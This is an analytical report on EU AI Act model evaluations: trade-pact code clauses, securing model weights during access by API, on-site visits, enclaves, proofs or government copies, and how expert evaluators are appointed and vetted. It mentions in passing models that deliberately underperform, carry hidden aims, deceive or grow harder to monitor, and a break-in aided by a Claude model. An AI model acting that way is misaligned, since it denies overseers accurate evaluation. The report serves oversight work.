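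The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has a clause limiting governments' access to source code. Tech Policy Press' *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code* describes the USMCA as the only American trade agreement with such a clause that Congress has approved. Brookings' *Trade in a digital interoperability era* asks whether the clause's exceptions would allow governments to enforce rules on AI. Regulators can obtain code for a specific investigation or inspection, which would probably cover an evaluation of one suspect model. A law requiring every provider to submit its code before release would be much harder to defend.

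The USMCA does not bind the EU, and the agreements with Britain and Japan protect only code owned by British or Japanese companies or individuals. An American provider could not rely on any of the three against the Commission, unless a subsidiary in Britain or Japan owned the code.

The scope of these clauses is also uncertain. Jones and colleagues point out that they may or may not cover training data, algorithms and APIs. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, so a clause might protect the programs around a model but leave the weights, its most valuable part, open to inspection.

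Critics fear that the exceptions will not keep up with regulators' needs. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the ban in the EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore limits accountability. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, makes a similar criticism of the EU–India agreement. She considers its exceptions largely reactive because they may allow a regulator to investigate after something has gone wrong, but not to audit a system beforehand.

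*Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, lists BSA among the industry groups seeking stronger rules to protect source code in the review of the USMCA.

Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove the clauses from Britain's agreements and protect developers through trade secret rules instead. If the clauses stay, they want a broad exception for regulation, modelled on the one the EU uses for data protection. A broad exception would make it easier for a government to demand code for commercial advantage and call it regulation. But with narrow exceptions, negotiators have to predict what regulators will need to inspect, and the EU and Britain agreed theirs in 2020, before either had a law on AI models.

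## How can access be given without exposing the model to theft?

Source code rules in trade agreements mainly guard against governments passing a company's secrets to its rivals. With weights, the greater danger is theft by someone outside the evaluation. Filters and usage limits work only while the model runs on its provider's computers, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without these protections and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

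Someone who steals a model's weights needs little else to use the model. In a report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), an American research institute, lists two other requirements. The first is enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. Training GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million. The second is knowledge of the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged), which a thief might infer from the weights. A theft also can't be undone, because nobody can recall the copies.

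### Another copy, another target

RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software and guessing passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of them. At least three could arise from an official evaluation: a less secure extra copy of the data, an outside supplier with access to information, and access the organisation itself approved.

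BSA cites this count to argue that regulators contradict themselves when they require providers to guard their weights and then demand access to them. The Code of Practice does require providers to protect their models against unauthorised release, access and theft, including by insiders, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

Giving evaluators access conflicts with protecting the weights only if the weights leave the provider's control. Providers already let some of their own engineers work with the weights under supervision, and evaluators could do the same without a second copy being made. RAND's count of 38 attack methods doesn't measure how much risk an evaluation adds, since most of them threaten the weights whether or not a regulator asks for access.

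Providers' own security is far from perfect. RAND defines five levels of protection for weights, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. In September, researchers from a small Indian security firm broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model (CBS News, 2026, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). A break-in does not necessarily give access to the weights, but it is a bad sign for the company's security.

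A second copy of a model's weights would add to the risk of theft, even though a government site might guard the model better than its provider does. Suppose the weights have a 2% chance of being stolen from the provider in a given year and a 0.5% chance of being stolen from the government site. If the two risks are independent, the chance of theft from at least one of them is about 2.5%. The extra half a percentage point may be worth accepting for an important finding, but not for one that evaluators could reach without a copy.

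### How long it takes to move a model

The size of a model's weights affects how easily someone can steal them. One trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying them out over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about 2.2 hours. If the provider caps the line at one megabit per second, copying takes about 93 days, which gives the provider much more time to notice the theft.

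*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, proposes such a cap. Hardware would enforce the cap, so that it would hold even if an intruder had defeated every other defence. A thief could still copy the model out in only 46 days by compressing each weight to half a byte, or bypass the cap by carrying a portable drive out of the building. The draft therefore also requires guarded entrances and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone.

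A line capped at one megabit per second need not delay most tests. If evaluators collect 100,000 answers of about 3,000 characters each, the text comes to 300 megabytes and takes 40 minutes to transfer. The model's internal activations are much larger. A model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes a number, generates two megabytes per token. The activations for one answer of 1,000 tokens would take almost four and a half hours to transfer. Evaluators should therefore analyse activations where the model runs and send out only the results.

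To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area. Evaluators looking for deliberate underperformance need that reasoning, so they would have to read it inside the area or get an exception.

Evaluators usually go to the weights instead of having the weights sent to them, because the weights are large and hard to host, while the test questions might fill only a few megabytes. Running a model with a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus room for the calculations. Retraining every weight can take several times as much memory. The evaluators would also need compatible software and a building secure enough to hold the model.

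Limiting connection speed protects source code much less than it protects weights. Ten megabytes of code would cross the capped connection in 80 seconds, and an engineer can remember a good idea without copying anything. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to methods for improving AI systems and identifies 44 ways those methods can leak, including casual conversations and visible screens. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people see all of it, which is another reason for evaluators to request only the relevant parts of the code.

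### Five ways to give access

| Arrangement | What evaluators can test | What the provider must trust | Main cost | Use on large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special API | Outputs, internal values and retraining, if the provider builds these functions | The evaluators' passwords and computers | Engineers' time | Yes, for retraining |
| Testing at the provider's site | Potentially everything, including source code | The visitors and the tools they bring | Supervision, screening and travel | Routine for employees, rare for outsiders |
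| Secure hardware | Whatever the approved programs can calculate | The chip maker, the cloud company and the shared software | Legal agreements and code review | One trial, with a model that fits on one accelerator |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether a result came from a particular model | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Much more computation | Not yet practical at scale |
| Government facility | Everything the provider hands over, without the provider watching | The state's buildings, networks and staff | Accelerators and a secure site | Possible now for published weights |

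### Special APIs and testing on site

With a special API, evaluators send a question and an instruction, such as to return the activations from one layer or to retrain the model on a set of examples. The provider's computers carry out the instruction and send back the result, while the weights stay with the provider. Parts of such an API already exist as commercial products. Charnock and colleagues mention that customers could retrain GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud without holding its weights.

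Some information about the model still gets out. Evaluators who see the probabilities of possible next words can work out details of the model's design, such as the width of its layers. With activations and gradients, they might in some cases recover some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues, citing Tlaie and Farrell (2025) among others, conclude that deeper access makes evaluations more reliable but also makes leaks more likely. Providers can reduce the risk by limiting how many internal values they return.

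An intruder can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. RAND includes this technique, known as distillation, in its 38 methods. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An evaluator's account would be very useful for distillation, because the provider has lifted its usage limits and may have switched off its filters. API access is safer than handing over the weights, but the evaluators' passwords need strong protection too.

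BSA goes too far in saying that this kind of access, with a record of what evaluators do, can fully achieve the AI Office's objectives. Evaluators can run only the experiments the provider has built into the API, and someone looking for a hidden aim in the model may not know in advance which ones will be useful. They also cannot tell from the answers alone whether the API is running the model that customers use, which is a serious gap when the provider is under investigation.

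Testing at the provider's site can solve part of this problem. Evaluators can use a company computer to examine the weights with their own tools and compare the model's fingerprint with that of the model on the live servers. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including background checks, escorts, reading rooms for documents and accounts that expire automatically.

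The evaluators' tools are a risk, since a program that analyses activations could also copy weights. Thiergart and colleagues would let only tested and approved software run near the weights. This is sensible, but if the provider approves the software, it will see the evaluators' methods before the test begins. Evaluators could instead have a third party check their tools, or use general-purpose tools on site and keep the questions secret until the last moment.

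### Secure hardware that neither side can read

Secure hardware, often called an enclave, is designed so that even the owner of the computer cannot read what it is processing. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used such hardware to keep a model's weights secret from the evaluators and the evaluators' questions secret from the provider.

The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a report containing fingerprints of all the software it has loaded. The provider and the evaluators each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the agreed software. They send in the weights and the questions, over encrypted connections, only after these checks succeed. The chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the two have chosen. The enclave destroys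 the key when it shuts down.

The provider and the evaluators may also want to hide parts of their programs from each other. The enclave can allow this if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The provider then knows that the evaluators' hidden code cannot contact the internet, even though the provider cannot read it.

A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI institute used the small 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. It showed that the parts worked together, but it did not protect anything valuable. The 2026 trial used Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100 accelerator. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with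 a separate set of secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The trial is good evidence that the method can run a real product, but weaker evidence that the two sides no longer need to trust each other. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. Here, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the signed report. Some of its code was also proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this, but it still had to trust Google not to read the questions.

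The trial provides little evidence about protection against theft because the weights never left Google's cloud. It did not test whether a provider would trust the method on a computer belonging to a government or a rival. Many of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which develops the software, so an independent trial on another organisation's computers would be valuable.

Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the computing overhead below 5%. They found people's time to be the larger obstacle, because both organisations had to negotiate legal agreements and review code. They plan to move on to groups of connected machines, which a model that needs 13 accelerators would probably require. Data travelling between chips would then need to be encrypted.

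Thiergart and colleagues point out two further gaps in today's hardware. First, manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks on the chip, so a provider that sent its weights to an enclave in a government building would still have to trust the people there. Second, an attacker could combine several permitted operations to extract data secretly. An approved list does not fully prevent this, because a hidden program could disguise pieces of the weights as test results. Limiting the size of the results would help a great deal, since a one-megabyte file can hold only a millionth of a one-terabyte model.

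### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its weights. It then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the answer came from the weights with that fingerprint. The evaluators can check the proof without seeing the weights.

This kind of proof would prevent a provider from secretly using a safer model to answer the evaluators' questions, which it could do through an API. But the evaluators would still need to know that the fingerprint belongs to the model customers get. They would also have to choose what to test, because a proof can confirm that a model gave 3,000 safe answers but can't identify which questions should come next.

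Producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Charnock and colleagues say that both proofs and enclaves must become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. For now, proofs are better suited to spot checks than to a full evaluation. The provider could prove a few answers that the evaluators pick at random after the test, which would make cheating risky and take much less computation than proving every answer.

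### A government facility

A state can also hold the weights itself. Its evaluators can then retrain the model, change any part of it and keep their methods secret. They can already do this with models whose weights are published, without any risk of theft.

For a closed model, the state would need a site at least as secure as the provider's. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, written for AI companies, gives an idea of what the highest security level would involve: no connection to outside networks, shielding against radio signals that could leak data, and tamper-resistant accelerators. They aim to make this level achievable by 2028 or 2029, but warn that such facilities take years to plan and build. A public authority that starts planning only when it needs a model's weights will therefore be too late.

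Providers have rarely had to consider such a transfer. Trask and colleagues write that usually only evaluators with close ties to a company, such as its employees, get access to the weights of the most advanced models. They know of no outside evaluator that has been given a copy of the weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

The strongest reason to give the government its own copy of a model is distrust of the provider. If the Commission suspected that a company was swapping models or adapting its filters during a test, it would have little reason to trust the company's API. Even then, evaluators could first try working on site, using the Commission's limits on logging to keep their questions secret. A copy makes most sense when the provider obstructs that work or when the tests would take months.

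### What the authority itself must secure

Article 78(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to protect the data they obtain with adequate and effective cybersecurity, and to delete it later. The Act does not define "adequate", but the term should at least mean that weights are no easier to steal from the authority than from the provider, since a thief will choose the less secure site.

CCIA Europe wanted the implementing regulation to include a strong cybersecurity provision based on Article 32 of the EU's data protection law, which ties security measures to the level of risk. It also objected that the draft required the Commission only to "take into account" whether an outside expert had security protocols. It wanted the protocols to be mandatory and the Commission to verify them, and it wanted experts to delete their data when their contracts ended.

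Article 3 of the European Commission's final regulation requires the Commission to "take into account and assess" an expert's security protocols before the appointment, and the expert must maintain appropriate ones throughout. But the regulation sets no minimum standard and does not require the Commission to reject an expert whose security is inadequate. CCIA Europe is right that adequate security should be a firm condition of appointment, at least for anyone who will handle weights, because a security check is a very small burden compared with the harm from a stolen model.

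The experts must also delete data they no longer need, but the regulation does not set a deadline or require proof. Proof would be difficult, because showing that one file is gone does not rule out other copies. Another advantage of APIs and enclaves is that they leave evaluators with no weights to delete.

The regulation does not name a secure facility where the Commission would keep weights, or specify the level of protection one would need. It allows a provider's outside advisers to read documents from the case file at the Commission's premises, but a reading room is very different from a site equipped to run and guard a one-terabyte model.

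The rules on sending information were also not written for weights. Article 14 normally requires documents and other information to be sent to the Commission digitally, with an electronic signature. It allows registered mail only in exceptional circumstances, and hand delivery only if mail is also impractical. For weights, Thiergart and colleagues instead recommend using an encrypted physical drive for any transfer too large for the capped line. The Commission can publish technical specifications for digital transfers, and it should decide how weights would be sent before it first requests them.

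BSA wanted to make the optional structured dialogue compulsory before every request for access. The provider knows best where its model is vulnerable, so the Commission should hold a dialogue when it is considering access to weights, unless it fears that the provider will use the time to hide something. The Commission can then write the result into the conditions of its decision. If it asks for a copy of the weights, those conditions should include where the copy will be kept, who may enter the room, how fast data may leave and when the copy will be destroyed.

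## How are the independent experts chosen?

The Commission needs people who can test the model, even if it has a secure room and a copy of the weights. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, days before the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is fewer than the 39 people who once checked only Huawei's products for Britain, and the AI Office has to supervise every provider of a general-purpose model sold in the EU.

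The number has grown slowly. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times article of 27 September that still put the office's AI safety unit, apparently the same unit, at about 40 people. Most of the new staff had probably joined other units or had not started yet.

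The European Commission expects to hire about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027 if the budget allows, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The posts are for specialists in testing models, interpreting their internals and protecting weights, as well as lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Applicants must be EU citizens and pass a selection test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. The citizenship rule excludes many of the people who test models in Britain and the United States, so the Commission can only appoint or contract them as outside experts.

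Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Even if the safety unit got every new post in 2027, it would have only about half that many people.

### Technical help already under contract

The European Commission began buying outside help before it had the power to order an evaluation. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six contracts, or lots. Four cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A fifth covers sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. The sixth is for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents.

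The five risk lots follow a similar plan. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to a particular harm, and at what point the risk becomes too high. It then builds tests that only the Commission can see, adds existing public tests, and writes a standard procedure for using them. The AI Office can also order more complex work, such as an uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help.

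FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. The contract lasts three years and includes assessments of leading models. For loss of control, the Commission hired METR, the testing company EquiStamp and the research group Epoch AI in late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The consultancy Technopolis won the lot on sociotechnical risks, according to its announcement, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

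These contracts are small. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the whole tender at €9.08 million. If all six lots run for three years, that is about €3 million a year, compared with £66 million a year for Britain's AI Security Institute. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* puts the CBRN lot at €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year shared among six organisations. This is enough to develop tests and run some of them, but probably not to examine every new leading model in depth.

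### Three routes to an appointment

Anyone who carries out an evaluation on the European Commission's behalf under Article 92 must be appointed as an expert. Hiring a contractor to build a test does not count as an appointment. Article 4 of the Commission's implementing regulation provides three ways to appoint experts.

The Commission's standard way to choose experts is a call for expressions of interest, a public invitation to apply that sets out the selection criteria. The Commission may put suitable applicants on a standing list and later appoint people from it without another selection procedure. A call suits specialist questions because the Commission can write the criteria to fit them. For a copyright case, it could ask for people who know how to reconstruct a crawler's path from its logs.

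A call for experts is poorly suited to an emergency because it can be slow. When the Commission used one to recruit the scientific panel, almost a year passed between the call and the appointments. A standing list would avoid that delay, but only if the Commission drew it up in advance. Article 4 neither requires a list nor sets a date for one.

The Commission has also invited applications for the scientific panel, for jobs in the AI Office and for workshops on evaluation, but none of these was a call for experts to carry out evaluations under Article 4. The panel's call produced a reserve list of suitable candidates who were not appointed, to be used for replacing members who leave. The Commission could not safely treat it as a standing list of evaluators, because the candidates applied for a different role.

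In urgent cases, the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It has already checked their qualifications, so it mainly needs to check their independence from the provider concerned and their security arrangements. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals, a panel member could start reading its logs within days.

Panel members serve as individuals, which limits the work they can do. A member may be able to review a model's reasoning or judge whether a provider's own test was sound, but may lack the staff or computers to run a test with 100,000 answers. Other appointed experts can apparently be organisations, because the regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's ownership, management and personnel.

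The third route, public procurement, is better for a large test campaign because a company or research group can commit a team, equipment and software for an agreed price and period. But a new tender takes months. The Commission published its tender for technical assistance before August 2025 and awarded contracts late that year.

The Commission might be able to appoint experts more quickly through its existing contracts, which already cover complex evaluations on request. It could argue that these contractors have been through a procurement procedure, as Article 4(3) requires. A provider could reply that the tender predates the regulation and asked for "technical assistance", not for experts to investigate a particular company. The Commission would have a stronger case if it appointed the contractor separately for each evaluation, after checking the contractor's links with the provider.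 Alternatively, the contractor could build the test and the AI Office's own staff could run it.

The Commission can also combine the routes. In an urgent case that needs a lot of testing, a panel member could start work at once and decide what to measure, while the Commission arranges for a contractor to run the tests.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to select all experts through open public procurement. That would let more organisations compete, but it would remove the only route certain to be fast. The argument for it is weakest for panel members, who already competed for their places in an open call.

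### How the Commission formed the scientific panel

The European Commission set up the panel under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, which sets detailed rules for its membership and work. It accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for 24 months, and the Commission can renew their terms.

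Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of research that had influenced the study of AI or its effects. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also required expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- testing what models can do and tend to do
- methods of assessing risk
- technical safeguards
- misuse of models, including for weapons and manipulation
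- cyberattacks
- the security of providers' weights and data
- risks that emerge from models themselves, such as deception
- measuring the computation used in training

These fields cover many of the questions that might come up in an evaluation. An expert on computation could check a provider's claim that training its model took just under 10²⁵ operations, and a security expert could advise on where to keep a copy of the weights. Copyright is not on the list, so the Commission may have to find that expertise elsewhere.

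At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have at least one member and no more than three, provided that suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields.

The European Commission's list of members follows these rules closely. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, and seven of them, including France, Germany and Poland, have three. Iceland and Norway have one each, which brings the total for these 29 countries to 49, one more than the minimum of 48. The other 11 members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come from eight countries, among them Britain, the United States and China.

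A quota of this kind can exclude a fourth excellent German in favour of a weaker candidate from a country with few specialists, but it also makes it harder for a government to dismiss the panel's advice as the view of a few large countries. That trade-off seems reasonable for advice. Skill matters more than geographical balance in an evaluation, and there the Commission can appoint experts from outside the panel, since Article 4 sets no nationality quota for them.

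The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Most of the others work at universities, and the rest work in independent research, in civil society or for organisations linked to the public sector.

The panel held its first regular meeting in the summer, then the special meeting on 9 October about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, and whether models were becoming harder to monitor. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

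Members first met in person at that second regular meeting, on 23 November. They discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on much the same risks as the 2025 tender covers. The panel had helped with an investigation within six months of its appointment, while still deciding what most of its own work would be.

The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum at the same time as the panel. The forum advises on the AI Act more broadly, and its members include companies as well as academics and civil society groups. The Commission can appoint evaluators directly from the panel but not from the forum.

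### Advice, alerts and evaluations

Panel members may advise the AI Office, warn it about a risk, or test a model for the Commission, and their powers differ greatly between these roles.

| | Advice | Qualified alert | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Usually the AI Office or a national authority | The panel | The Commission |
| Who does the work | Members chosen for the task | Members chosen to draft it; a majority of the panel must approve it | Experts appointed by the Commission, from the panel or elsewhere |
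| Right of access to the model | None | None, though the panel can ask the Commission to request information | Whatever the Commission's decision specifies |
| Result | An opinion or recommendation, normally published | The AI Office decides whether to act | Findings for the Commission |

Suppose a member learns of evidence that a new model can break into hospital networks. As an adviser, the member could tell the AI Office which test would measure this ability. To raise an alert, the member would have to persuade at least 30 colleagues that the model posed a concrete risk at EU level. Neither role would entitle the member to see anything the public cannot. The member could examine the model's weights or turn off its filters only after the Commission had ordered an evaluation and appointed the member to it.

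The AI Office has considerable influence over the panel's work. Together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, it runs the secretariat, which assigns members to tasks after consulting the chair. Members are reimbursed for travel, but they receive a fee only if they lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested. They may therefore not be paid for work on an alert they begin themselves. This is a poor incentive, because an independent warning is most useful when the AI Office has overlooked a risk. The Commission could correct this by paying members for their work on any alert that the panel votes to issue.

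### Should people who raise an alert also evaluate the model?

CCIA Europe objected in April to the direct appointment of panel members as evaluators. One of the panel's main tasks is to warn the AI Office about systemic risks, and the association argued that having the panel's members also carry out evaluations raises concerns about impartiality and conflicts of interest. It also pointed out that the Act does not list evaluations among the panel's tasks, and wanted experts to be independent of the Commission and the AI Board.

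The legal part of this objection is weak. Article 92(2) of the Act expressly names the scientific panel as a source of experts. The panel as a body has no power to evaluate a model, but the Commission may appoint its members individually. The Act requires experts to be independent of providers. Full independence from the Commission would be hard to reconcile with their role, since they evaluate models on its behalf.

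The concern about impartiality is more serious. Someone who has publicly warned that a model is dangerous may be reluctant to report that it is not, and could read an ambiguous result as confirmation. Even if the evaluator is honest, the provider could easily accuse them of bias.

Panel members who supported an alert might be biased when they evaluate the model, but the Commission can mostly avoid this by appointing other members. An alert could pass with 31 votes, which would leave 29 members who had not supported it. Those who voted against it might be biased in the other direction, so it would be better to appoint members who took no part in drafting the alert and have no strong public position on the model. If the whole panel supported the alert, the Commission could appoint a contractor or someone from a standing list.

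The people who raised the alert may understand the suspected danger better than anyone, so excluding them from the evaluation altogether would waste their knowledge. They could explain what they think the model can do and suggest how to test it, while others run the test and interpret the results. Before they start, the evaluators should write down which results would confirm the suspicion and which would count against it, so that neither side can change the criteria after seeing the results.

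The same issue could soon arise with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Commission decides to evaluate their models, some panel members will already have helped write questions for the investigation. Asking how many incidents there were is much less of a commitment than voting for an alert, and it should not disqualify anyone. But it would be sensible for the Commission to record who contributed what.

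### Scoring the evaluators that providers hire

Article 4 does not apply to external evaluators, because providers engage them. But the AI Office has to decide how much weight to give their findings when it checks whether a provider has assessed its model's risks properly.

At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It had selected 20 organisations for the workshop, and experts from 19 took part. The European Commission published a report on the discussion on 21 October.

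To qualify, evaluators should know both the risk area they are testing, such as biology or cybersecurity, and how to test a model. To be independent, they should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence.

The AI Office chose workshop participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some were probably commenting on a system that would later be used to score their own organisations. Those participants had an interest in criteria they could meet, but they also knew best which criteria were workable, and the office would have learned less without them.

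A score gives more information than a pass or fail, but a total can be misleading. Suppose evaluators can earn ten points for qualifications and ten for independence. A highly qualified team that depends on the provider for most of its income might score ten and two, while a competent and fairly independent team scores six and six. Both total 12 points, but the first team's report deserves much less trust if it clears the model. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent expertise from making up for dependence.

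If the minimum were too high, however, more providers might find no evaluator who met it and use the Code of Practice's exemption for unsuccessful searches, which could lead to fewer outside tests. The AI Office could reduce this risk by publishing evaluators' scores, with their consent, so that providers could not easily claim that they had found nobody suitable.

The office says the report gives its current view, which may change as evaluation methods develop. At another workshop in January 2027, it plans to discuss evaluators who work inside the companies.

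## What keeps the experts independent and discreet?

The AI Office's proposed scores would cover only the evaluators that providers hire. Article 3 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lists the ties to providers that the Commission must consider when it appoints experts itself. None of these ties automatically excludes a candidate.

The experts also have to be discreet, because they may see source code, weights or training methods that a rival would pay a great deal for.

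### Ties that count but do not exclude

Under Article 3(1) of the European Commission's regulation, the Commission must consider any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that an expert shares with a provider. For example, a testing company would share ownership with a provider that had bought a tenth of its shares, and it would share governance if the same person sat on both boards.

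The Commission must also consider contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over the previous 12 months, and it can look further back.

Previous appointments as an evaluator for the Commission are also a factor, but the regulation does not specify whether they count for or against a candidate. Experts who have done the job well have shown that they can be trusted. But those who rely on the Commission for regular work may hesitate to tell it that its suspicions are unfounded.

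The Commission has to "take into account" all these ties, so it can appoint someone who has them. But Article 92(2) of the AI Act requires appointed experts to meet the criteria for the scientific panel, which include independence from any provider. The ties are therefore evidence of whether a candidate meets that requirement.

A stricter rule applies to members of the scientific panel, but not to evaluators from outside it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for a provider or having a contract with one during their term if this could affect their independence. The condition is sensible because without it, even a paid chatbot subscription would be barred.

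If the Commission appoints a panel member as an evaluator, it must also check whether the evaluation could compromise the member's current work for the panel. If so, someone else takes over the panel work.

### What experts must declare

Every appointed expert must declare any interest that could compromise their independence or reasonably appear to. This includes relevant interests of close family members.

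The form that the European Commission used for the panel gives an idea of what this involves. It asks about the past five years of:

- jobs, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts
- roles in an organisation's decisions or on its scientific advisory body
- support for the candidate's research or institution, including support other than money
- expert opinions and positions in which the candidate represented an interest

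Candidates must also declare patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect, and current investments of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the field. They must declare a smaller investment if it carries at least 5% of the votes.

Answering "yes" to a question does not disqualify a candidate. If the Commission finds a conflict of interest, it can reject the candidate, or appoint them but keep them out of certain discussions, drafting work or votes.

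Article 68(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the panel's declarations to be public. The European Commission publishes them together with the members' biographies. Article 3 does not require the same for evaluators from outside the panel. This is a weakness, because journalists and rival companies are good at spotting ties left out of a declaration, but only if they can read it. If naming evaluators during an investigation would expose them to pressure or hacking, the Commission could publish their declarations afterwards.

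### Too few experts without ties

Strict independence rules are difficult to apply because people learn to test the most advanced models mainly by working with them. Before a model's release, that usually means working for the provider or at its invitation. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, notes that the best people often have research grants from industry, contracts to attack models to find weaknesses, or joint policy work with companies. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, thinks this is acceptable if enough panel members have no such ties and the panel as a whole is impartial.

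The panel includes people with this kind of experience. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded the external evaluator Apollo Research. This doesn't show that they are biased, and their experience is probably part of why they are useful.

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that the Commission cannot "manage" conflicts of interest and must avoid them altogether, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL expects no difficulty finding excellent academics without conflicts, since the EU and its member states already fund many of them.

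Zenner's argument works better for the panel than for an evaluation. On a panel of 60, one biased member has one vote, and the others can object. An evaluation might depend on two or three people to choose the tests and interpret the results, which may be too few for their biases to cancel out.

But ICCL is probably too optimistic about the supply of experts. Publicly funded academics can judge whether a test is sound, but few of them have retrained a leading company's model or searched its activations for a hidden aim. For those tasks, the Commission may have to choose between an expert with some past ties and one without that experience.

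### How medicines and food regulators handle the problem

Other EU bodies also depend on experts who have worked with the industry they regulate. Under its policy in force since May 2025, the European Medicines Agency (2024) generally excludes anyone who currently works for a pharmaceutical company, advises one on general matters, whether paid or unpaid, or has a financial interest in one.

Restrictions for past jobs and consultancy last three years. During that time, ordinary committee members need only stay away from the products of the company concerned, or in some cases from a single product, so a chemist who left one drug maker last year can still assess another's drugs. Only the chairs of the main committees must have had no such job or consultancy in the past three years.

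If only a few people have the necessary expertise and all have conflicts of interest, the agency can invite one as an "expert witness". The witness gives evidence and answers questions, but takes no part in the discussion or the conclusions.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) asks experts to declare their interests from the past five years and to update their declarations at least once a year (EFSA, 2024). But it excludes them for only two years after they have worked for or advised a company on matters within their group's remit. Experts may not currently work for or hold investments in companies affected by EFSA's work. Private funding may make up at most 25% of an expert's research budget in the relevant field.

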